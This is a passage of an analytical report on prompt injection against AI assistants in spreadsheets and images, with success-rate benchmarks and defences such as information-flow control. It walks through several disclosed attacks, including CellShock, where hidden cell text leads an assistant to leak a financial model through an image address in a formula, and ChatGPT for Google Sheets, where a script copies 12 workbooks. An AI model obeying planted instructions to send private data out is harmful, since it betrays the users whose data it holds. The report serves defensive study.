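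*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Simple classifiers could recover the colour from a model's early layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The models therefore encoded the colour in the image even when they answered with the usual one. This result may not carry over to the analyst's screenshot, because it concerns a conflict between an image and learned knowledge, and because reading a digit in a dense table is harder than recognising blue.

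An abrupt switch under blur is weaker evidence. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model's accuracy on images alone fell gradually with blur, but when the image and text conflicted, the model switched sharply to following the text. The formula above can produce such a switch without any change in the weights, because a small loss of visual evidence can move s past zero.

To separate the explanations in the analyst's case, a tester could exchange the two figures and also show the screenshot alone:

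| Explanation | Cell 4%, screenshot 14% | Cell 14%, screenshot 4% | Screenshot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the screenshot | 14% | 4% | Correct |
| It prefers the cell | 4% | 14% | Correct |
| It finds 4% more plausible | 4% | 4% | Correct |
| It misreads the screenshot | 4% or a third figure | 14% or a third figure | Wrong |

When both sources are present, a model that prefers the cell can give the same answers as one that misreads the screenshot, so the last column is essential. It has to record the exact figure, because an overlap score could hide the error. An answer that matches none of the sources is also informative, because a model that prefers one source should give a number that appears in one of them. Where possible, Ghosh and colleagues chose false values that appeared nowhere in the chart, so that a model could not arrive at the report's answer by reading the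 wrong bar. The tester would also have to run each combination in both orders, because a preference for whatever comes last could otherwise look like a preference for screenshots.

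## How have instructions hidden in spreadsheets led to data leaks?

A stranger who supplies data for the "Benchmarks" sheet can spoil the analyst's comparison with a false figure, and may also be able to get the forecast from her "Model" sheet by putting an instruction in the same cells. Between August 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported leaks of this kind in four commercial assistants. The reports describe demonstrations, not real thefts.

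### From an imported cell to a stranger's server

The case closest to the analyst's is CellShock, in which PromptArmor tested Anthropic's add-in for Excel in November 2025. The attack went as follows:

1. A user built a financial model in a new workbook and copied industry growth figures from an outside source into a second sheet. The copied cells included an instruction in blue letters on a blue background.
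2. She asked Claude to summarise her model against the industry data and generate a visualisation.
3. Claude read both sheets. The hidden text described a private tool for drawing pictures of spreadsheet data and told Claude to use it if anyone wanted a visualisation.
4. Claude asked for permission to edit the workbook, and she agreed.
5. Claude summarised the confidential model, added the summary to a web address that the attacker controlled, and wrote a formula in an empty cell to load a picture from that address.
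6. Excel requested the picture, and the summary appeared in the log of the attacker's server.

The user couldn't see the instruction, but Claude could read it, since text versions of a worksheet usually leave out font colours. The instruction also fit her request for a visualisation of her model and the benchmarks, because it only changed how Claude would produce it. A check on whether the assistant had strayed from its task might have found nothing wrong, since the operation and the target roughly matched her request.

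Willison calls the combination behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. The analyst's workbook meets the first two conditions once she pastes in the benchmarks, and an assistant that can write formulas meets the third.

Hostile text can also enter a spreadsheet without anyone choosing a bad source. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists vendors' templates, incoming emails that software turns into spreadsheet rows, and tables exported from a firm's own systems as possible routes. A customer or job applicant may have filled in some of the fields in an exported table.

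### Private text in a request for a picture

The last two steps of CellShock are also a cross-modal flow, this time carrying data out. To load an online picture, Excel sends the picture's full web address to the server, whose owner can read any text in it. Claude's summary, which included revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins, left the workbook this way. The server returned a white one-pixel picture, so the cell still looked empty.

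The private text was in the address used to request the image, so a filter that inspected the image would have found only one blank pixel. To catch the leak, a filter would have to treat the address as outgoing data.

*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, traces leaks through image loading back to Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot. In Rehberger's 2023 demonstration with ChatGPT, the chat window loaded the image, but in CellShock, Excel loaded it, so making Anthropic's chat window safer would not have prevented the leak.

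According to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, security researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in white text across several sheets of a workbook. When a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the workbook, Copilot searched for recent company emails instead. It encoded the emails' text and put it in a link inside a diagram written in Mermaid, a notation that software turns into charts. The diagram looked like a login button with a padlock. If the user clicked it to see the supposedly protected document, the emails went to Logue's server.

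Logue's attack needed that click. He noted that an earlier attack on the code editor Cursor needed no click, because a Mermaid diagram loaded a remote image automatically.

### What the assistants could reach

In Logue's case, the hostile file was a spreadsheet, but the stolen text came from the user's mailbox, which Copilot could search. If the analyst's assistant had the same access, an attacker could steal her emails even if she kept her forecast in a separate file.

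PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack nearly identical to CellShock. Ramp, a finance software company, offers a spreadsheet with a built-in assistant. The user imported industry statistics that contained instructions hidden in white text on a white background, then asked the assistant to compare the statistics with her financial model. The assistant put data from the financial model into a request for an image, as Claude had, but did so without asking her first.

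The leak described in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* was much larger. OpenAI had released the add-on less than a month earlier, and it already had over 185,000 downloads. White text in an imported sheet led ChatGPT to run an external script with the permissions the user had granted the add-on. The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server, found a link to a budget workbook in the stolen data, and took that workbook too. It kept following links until it had copied 12 workbooks.

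A formula can leak only the data the assistant writes into it, but a script can keep searching for more data. PromptArmor also used the script to cover the ChatGPT sidebar with a copy controlled by the attacker, who could then record the user's prompts or persuade her to reconnect other apps. In a second version, the script opened a window that prompted her for her login details.

| Product | User's request | What left | Approval asked | Vendor's change |
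|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Summarise a workbook | Recent emails | None reported, but the user had to click a fake login button | Removed clickable links from diagrams |
| Claude for Excel (November 2025) | Summarise the model against industry data and visualise it | Summary of a financial model | Yes, but the window did not show the formula | New warning that shows the formula, and a new default model |
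| Ramp Sheets (February–March 2026) | Compare the model with industry statistics | Data from a financial model | None | Says it resolved the issue |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets (May 2026) | Update the model with imported data | 12 workbooks | None, even with automatic edits turned off | Removed the model's ability to write scripts |

PromptArmor says the user in the ChatGPT case asked for help integrating the imported data. But a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News quoted the demonstration's prompt, in which the user told ChatGPT to follow the "step-by-step workflow" in the imported sheet. The commenter argued that the attack had therefore manipulated the user, not the model.

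The objection is partly right. Developers train language models to disregard instructions in data, and this user asked ChatGPT to follow them, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do after an ordinary request for a comparison. But the user had authorised an update to her model, and nothing in her prompt covered sending a dozen workbooks to a stranger. She could not see the white text, and someone else had written the steps in what she called "the step-by-step workflow".

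None of the reports gives an attack success rate. Each shows that an attack worked at least once, after an unknown number of attempts. Logue tested his instructions extensively before settling on the final version, and Microsoft at first had trouble reproducing the result. This suggests his attack may have been sensitive to small changes, though the trouble could also have come from Microsoft's test setup.

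### Why the user's approval didn't help

In CellShock, the user had a chance to stop the attack. Before Claude edited the workbook, a window labelled "Add visualization" appeared with a message that Claude wanted to set a cell range. This was accurate, since she had asked for a visualisation and writing a formula does set a cell. But the window didn't show the web address inside the formula, so she approved the edit without seeing what made it harmful.

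Checking the workbook afterwards would have been too late, because Excel requests the picture as soon as the formula is in the cell. Anthropic's October 2025 help page, *Claude for Excel*, advised users to review changes before finalising their work and pointed out that Excel can undo them. That is good advice for correcting a wrong number, but undoing an edit can't recover data that has already been sent.

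In some runs, Claude removed the formula before the user could review it. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, mistook the empty cell for an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart. The request had already gone out by then, and the user would have found the chart she wanted, with no trace of the formula in the cell.

Excel has its own warnings about workbooks that connect to the internet, but they did not appear either. PromptArmor identified five situations in which Excel omits them:

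- The user created the workbook on her own device.
- She marked the document as trusted.
- She marked its location as trusted.
- She has already allowed linked data in the current session.
- Her settings always allow linked data.

The first applied in the demonstration. Excel treated the workbook as the user's own, which it was, but some of its cells had been copied from a stranger. The copied text had no provenance label that Excel could check.

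Ramp's assistant inserted the formula without asking for approval. The attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets worked even with the "Apply edits automatically" setting turned off. The setting applied to edits, and a script can read a workbook and send its contents elsewhere without editing anything. A user who had turned off automatic edits could reasonably have expected ChatGPT to ask before running outside code. The stop button did not interrupt a script that had already started.

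In Logue's attack, the user's click on the fake button served as approval, but she thought she was logging in. Even if she had looked at the address behind the button, she would have seen encoded text instead of recognisable emails.

For approval to work, the window has to appear before any data leaves and show the destination and the data in readable form. A message such as "This will send your revenue projections to a website you have not used before" would have given the CellShock user a real choice. The software that inspects the formula should produce this message, not the model, because an instruction that has misled the model could also affect how it describes its own action.

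Even a well-designed approval window may fail if it appears too often or if one approval covers too many actions. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* reports that a product called GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for approval once per session and then allows further edits. A user who approves a harmless change might therefore also allow a later edit that leaks data.

### What the vendors changed

PromptArmor recorded its attack on Claude for Excel on 18 November 2025 and informed Anthropic. When PromptArmor tested the add-in again on 24 November, Anthropic had added a warning for content that can contact an outside server. The warning did not always appear, and PromptArmor suspected that a language model decided when to show it. The warning also did not display certain invisible characters, so an address could contain data that even a careful user would not see.

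PromptArmor's later article on Ramp describes the same warning more favourably, as a red notice that shows the full formula. It does not mention either weakness, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had fixed them by then.

The second change was a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5. PromptArmor found it significantly more resistant to the attack but gave no figures. The attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users could select at the time. A later version of the help page, Anthropic's *Claude in Excel*, lists Opus 4.5 as the only model, so users could no longer choose the model used in the demonstration. However, the public version of the add-in also let users upload files and images directly to the chat, which created a new route for hidden instructions.

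Anthropic knew about this kind of leak before PromptArmor's report. In its October help page, it wrote that its own testing had found cases in which Claude could be manipulated into sharing sensitive information through formulas. It also listed 20 risky spreadsheet functions and wrote that users could approve all of Claude's actions. PromptArmor's report is compatible with this account, because it showed that the approval step existed but gave users too little information.

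The early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude in Excel* expands the list to 24 entries and states that a confirmation window appears when Claude uses one of them. Both versions list the picture function under file system access, although in CellShock it contacted a website, so someone who checked only the entries for fetching external data would miss it. The list also omits ordinary hyperlinks, which PromptArmor counts as a possible way for data to leak if the user clicks one.

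Following the page's advice to use only trusted spreadsheets would have prevented the leak, but the user in the demonstration had created the workbook herself and could easily have trusted it. PromptArmor similarly advises organisations to keep untrusted content out of workbooks that hold sensitive data. But the analyst needs outside data to compare a firm with its industry, so following this advice would mean giving up much of what she wants the assistant for.

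Ramp took longer to reply. PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said the report had arrived while it was changing disclosure programmes. On 16 March, it announced that it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor quotes this announcement but does not describe the fix or report a new test, so the only evidence for the fix is Ramp's own statement.

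Logue reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft on 15 August 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September. daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, a summary of Logue's post, also reports that users can no longer interact with dynamic content in the diagrams. This change stops data from leaking through the diagrams even if Copilot obeys the hidden text. Logue received no reward because Microsoft's bounty programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot.

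PromptArmor wrote to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, received only an automated reply, followed up twice and published on 27 May. PromptArmor also criticised OpenAI's documentation for not mentioning that the model could run privileged scripts or that hidden instructions could manipulate it. After publication, a Hacker News commenter who signed as Max from OpenAI's security team wrote that the report had slipped "through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". Max said OpenAI had removed the model's ability to generate code in Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office programs. Max expected this to eliminate the risk to users of the add-on, and said OpenAI was re-evaluating how it isolates such code and would review similar features in other products.

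Removing scripts stops the attack that PromptArmor demonstrated. The statement doesn't mention formulas, so it is unclear whether the add-on could still leak data the way Claude and Ramp's assistant did. OpenAI had already published a defence against leaks through web addresses, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warned that some of the company's own developers might not know about it. The ChatGPT attack used a script, so it doesn't prove that developers were unaware of the defence, but it does show that a new product can leak data in ways that older protections don't cover.

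PromptArmor published three of the four cases and has a commercial interest in them, because it sells a service that monitors AI products for security risks. Its articles invite readers to learn more or book a demonstration. This is a reason to discount its broader claims. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* calls the pattern consistent across Anthropic, Ramp, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but it documents in detail only the attacks on Anthropic and Ramp. The basic findings are much better supported, because all three vendors made changes after the reports and none disputed in its response that the attack worked.

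### A flaw in Excel itself

In March 2026, Microsoft fixed another Excel flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-26144, that could have made Copilot leak data. News coverage linked it to prompt injection, but Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), classifies it as cross-site scripting and does not use the term "prompt injection". In cross-site scripting, a program builds a web page from someone else's content without neutralising it, so part of that content can run as code.

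According to the advisory, an attacker could have caused Copilot's Agent mode to send data out over the network. The attacks in the four demonstrations depended on a model following hostile text, and programmers cannot guarantee that a model won't do that. The initial fault in this case was in ordinary software, so programmers could fix it by making Excel handle the input correctly.

The advisory does not explain how the code would have controlled Copilot. The code might have given Copilot a written instruction, in which case prompt injection could have been the second stage, or it might have used Copilot's functions directly. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of cross-site scripting and indirect prompt injection, which is more than Microsoft claimed. It also reports that just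 viewing a file in the preview pane would trigger the attack, but the advisory states that the preview pane is not an attack vector.

Experts also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Microsoft rated it critical, with a score of 7.5 out of 10, and judged that the attack needed no action by the user. Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) called it essentially a "zero-click" leak. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 4.7, according to the copy in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), because it judged that the attack required user action and put less data at risk.

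When Microsoft released the fix, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw and considered them unlikely. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in its assessment, which GCVE (2026) reproduces.

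## How often do these attacks succeed on current systems, and have they been seen outside tests?

The spreadsheet demonstrations did not include success rates. AI companies publish some success rates for prompt injection in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. Independent firms also run their own tests.

### Results for the newest models

The most recent independent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security firm Gray Swan. Its indirect prompt injection test measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models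 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on which model the victim uses. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor result for Nvidia's model suggests that this did not bias the results in Nvidia's favour.

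Among the companies, Anthropic has published the most detail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws on the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be about 2%. On a general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

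*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own robustness scores from October were 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score presumably means that about 3% of the indirect attacks worked. Cross rightly treats it as the more important score for agents that read outside content.

VentureBeat set the companies' spring 2026 cards side by side, and they differed so much that a reader could hardly compare them. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four surfaces, or settings in which an agent works (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). For three of these, it showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, using known attacks, for one surface, connectors to outside services. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x.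 A score against known attacks is less informative than one against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack when the model resists.

None of these results separates instructions in images or spreadsheets from instructions in text. Anthropic, for instance, has divided its results for adaptive attackers into coding, computer use and browser use. The analyst could learn from these results how well a model resists attacks in a browser, but not whether her screenshot is riskier than her imported cells.

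The closest substitute is graphical computer use, in which an agent works largely from pictures of the screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

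The newer Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that on a separate Gray Swan test, most of the model's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Screenshots may be part of the reason. The tasks and available actions also differ between settings, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the image.

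PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to the analyst's work because it uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model contradicts this.

### Why these rates don't form a ranking

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The contest's figure for Nemotron is very different from the first one.

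| Model | Test | What the percentage counts | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark | Compromised within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan benchmark | Compromised within 15 attacks | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan benchmark | Compromised within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | November contest | Successes per attempt | 11.4% | Gray Swan |
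| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test in the July system card | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | Indirect injections not resisted | About 3% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

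Much of the difference between Nemotron's two rates could come from the number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 11.4% and k = 15, this is 84%, not far from the benchmark's 94.3%. But the attacks were different, and Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

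The formula is also too simple to convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The real rate rose more slowly, probably because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others attacks succeeded within a few attempts.

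Testers also calculate success rates differently. If an attacker tries 100 attacks in each of ten scenarios and exactly one works in each, the success rate is 1% per attack but 100% per scenario. This may explain why Opus 4.5 looks much safer in a browser test by Anthropic, where an adaptive attacker also had 100 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that worked, which was 8.0% without added safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones.

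Even results from the same firm can be hard to compare. Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% is not evidence that it is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first with 2.3%. Both rates allow 15 attempts, but Gray Swan now uses version 2.0 of its benchmark, and Opus 5's July figure may come from an easier version.

All these tests could also miss slow attacks, such as an instruction that an agent saves in its memory and acts on weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that span several sessions.

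### What happens when the words are in an image

At Cisco, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 harmful requests both as typed text and as images of black letters on a white background. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. A grader based on GPT-4o counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained any information that could help with the harmful aim.

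Cisco calls this typographic prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak. The results are therefore better evidence of when a model can read and act on words in a picture than of how often a hidden instruction would succeed against the analyst.

In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, attacks with letters 6 pixels high succeeded between 0.3% and 24% of the time, depending on the model. Success rates rose steeply as letter height increased to about 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that the models could reliably read text of that size or larger.

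GPT-4o gave harmful help 7.7% of the time when the request appeared in an image in 20-pixel letters, compared with 35.6% when it was typed. Claude's rates were 16.4% and 46.6%. Against Mistral and Qwen, images worked nearly as well as typed text once the letters were legible. Lee and colleagues, however, found that moving requests into an image made attacks on three open models more successful. An image can evidently raise or lower the success rate, depending on the model and how the request is presented.

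Blurring or rotating the picture affected the models unevenly. Moderate blur made almost no difference to Mistral, which still gave harmful help in 73.5% of cases, but it lowered Qwen's rate by 10 percentage points. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate to 0.7%. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for every model except GPT-4o, whose rate fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that takes little compute to check. They measured the distance between each typed request and its picture using two embedding models, which turn text and images into vectors that lie close together when the content is similar. The attack worked more often when the distance was shorter, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.99.

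They suggest using this distance to flag risky images. But the distance seems mostly to reflect how legible the words are, and a harmless invoice would also lie close to its own text. The team knew the text in each image, but a defender who doesn't would have to compare incoming images with a collection of known attacks, and a newly worded attack might not resemble any of them. The published correlations don't show how many attacks such a filter would catch or how many ordinary screenshots it would block.

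*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) reported 594 attacks using medical images on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four were susceptible, even to instructions in an image that people would easily overlook. These models are now old. The Gray Swan results suggest that the best current models resist prompt injection much better in general, but the results include no separate figure for medical images.

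### Injections on the public web

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence is a survey of web pages from April 2026. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, set out to count the instructions that people have already planted for AI systems. They worked as follows:

1. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.
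2. They searched the pages, and the headers that a server sends along with each page, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections.
3. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.
4. They reviewed all 31,206 matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials, news articles and other text that merely discussed such attacks. This left 15,387 injections.

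Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team searched the other two sources for suspicious phrases. That data contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. An agent that opened 1,000 Common Crawl pages at random would have less than a 1% chance of encountering an injection, although the paper calls them widespread. The pages with injections were concentrated on 285 hosts.

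The team sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
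| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The website's own operator had planted the instruction in about 78% of cases, and the main targets were programs that collect content from websites. Only 13 of the injections were attempts at theft, of which nine were aimed at the developer's standing instructions and four at other secrets. The job applicant in David C's example has real counterparts, since 48 injections promoted a candidate to hiring software. The 1,521 promotional injections are also a practical concern for anyone who asks an assistant to compare products.

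About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments. Others used barely visible text, as in the spreadsheet cases. The study counted 2,397 injections with poor contrast, but its threshold also covers text that is merely hard to read.

The low count for data theft is weak evidence about the analyst's risk because of how the study searched for injections. It looked for known phrases, many of which tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the injections it found try to replace the model's task outright. A subtler instruction, like the description of a fake drawing tool in CellShock, might contain none of these phrases. The search also matched stored text, so it would have missed words that exist only as pixels in an image. It could find an instruction in a table on a web page, but not in a workbook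 that a supplier emails to the analyst.

To test the injections, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages, each supplied in one of four formats. Models followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure may help a model tell that a sentence comes from a comment or header rather than from the user. If so, converting a spreadsheet to comma-separated text could remove a similar clue, though the study did not test spreadsheets.

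Reports of attacks on particular victims are harder to interpret. Chu cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed and a flaw called ShadowPrompt in Claude's browser extension as confirmation that attackers already exploit AI agents, but neither is a case of a stranger's image or spreadsheet causing a real leak. In the campaign, the spies directed Claude themselves, which is misuse by the person writing the prompt. The extension flaw shows that an attack was possible, not that a criminal carried one out.

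## Which defences limit the flow of untrusted content, and what do they cost?

A model that resists 98% of planted instructions still follows some of them, so developers also build defences around the model. Some try to recognise malicious instructions, while others limit what untrusted content can cause, even if nobody detects an attack. In CellShock, the first kind would have had to work out that a description of a drawing tool was hostile. The second kind would have blocked any formula that sent the financial model to an unknown server, however innocent the text behind it looked.

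### Recognising a bad instruction

Developers can run a separate detector on incoming content, train the model to ignore instructions in data, or put a warning in the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested all three on text. Their agent held a secret token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server, and it had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the token elsewhere. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do.

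GPT-4o never leaked the token when the instruction was blunt. When the page presented the leak as a routine technical step, the model leaked the token in 40% of attempts, and two of the wordings worked every time. In a second run, the rate was 31.9% when the system prompt prohibited sending the token elsewhere and 38.1% when it didn't. The rule made little difference, apparently because the model treated the leak as part of its task.

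The table shows how often the disguised instructions worked under different defences. The two models ran in different test setups, so their rates can't be compared.

| Defence | Model | Leaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidentiality rule | GPT-4o | 31.9 |
| Rule listing specific forbidden behaviours | GPT-4o | 48.8 |
| The same list, extended to sending the token "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0 |
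| None | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 |
| Separate input channel for the page | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 |
| SecAlign, a version trained to ignore instructions in that channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 |
| Planner that never sees the page, reader that never holds the token | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |

The broad rule worked much better than the list alone, but the list may not be worse than the original rule. Two identical runs with the original rule differed by 8 percentage points, and the rates for the three rules come from 160, 80 and 120 attempts. With no leaks in 120 attempts, the true rate under the broad rule could be about 3%. Rahman and Kim tried new wordings of the attack, but these failed even against the original rule, so they don't show whether the broad rule would stop a new attack that works.

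The broad rule would be harder to use in an office. The token had no legitimate use in the test, but the analyst may well want to send her forecast to her manager, which a rule against sending it in any form would forbid.

SecAlign's training did not carry over to an agent with a secret and a tool for sending it. A faulty setup does not explain this, because when the page contained a standard injection of the type SecAlign was trained to resist, the untrained model followed it in all 20 attempts and SecAlign followed it in none.

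The detector did best, flagging all 80 disguised attacks and no clean pages. It was GPT-4o-mini, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or send a secret. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound, because the detector's prompt described the behaviour it had to find, and an attacker who adapts to a detector may get past it. A detector for the analyst's assistant would also have to examine the screenshot after its last conversion and, like COMIC, could assess only what it could read.

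### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control takes a different approach. The software keeps a provenance label with each piece of data and uses the labels to decide what an agent may do with it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this type from Microsoft, called FIDES. Its labels cover integrity, which depends on who could have written the data, and confidentiality, which depends on who may read it. When the software combines two values *x* and *y*, the result gets a new label:

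writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the analyst and her manager may read the forecast, while anyone may read the imported benchmarks. Then only the analyst and her manager may read a comparison of the forecast with the benchmarks. A stranger could have influenced the comparison, because some of the benchmarks could have been written by a stranger. With the simpler labels "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted.

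CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such labels with Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It never sees the chat.
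2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages. It labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts Bob's address from the messages.
4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable, with a label derived from the messages.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a short piece of code that allows or denies the call.

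An instruction hidden in the chat can't add a step, because the planner finishes the program before any model reads the chat, but it can still make the second model return a false address. To guard against this, a policy can use the labels to block a message whose recipient came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL performs this check while the program runs, so a long task may fail near its end. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can send a faulty plan back to the planner for repair, but it may reject some safe plans because its check covers paths the program would not take.

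FIDES plans one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results directly, while the software replaces untrusted ones with variable names. If a step depends on what a variable contains, the planner can have an isolated model answer a question about it, and the software can restrict that answer to yes or no. A policy might allow an action that depends on this answer, because a single yes or no can't carry a written instruction.

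### What the checks cost on office tasks

Both systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance, but Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL loses substantially more performance on tasks whose steps depend on the content the agent reads.

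The FIDES results show where such losses occur. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, both using GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed AgentDojo had misclassified, and the task rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace (%) | Travel (%) | Banking (%) | Slack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
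| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

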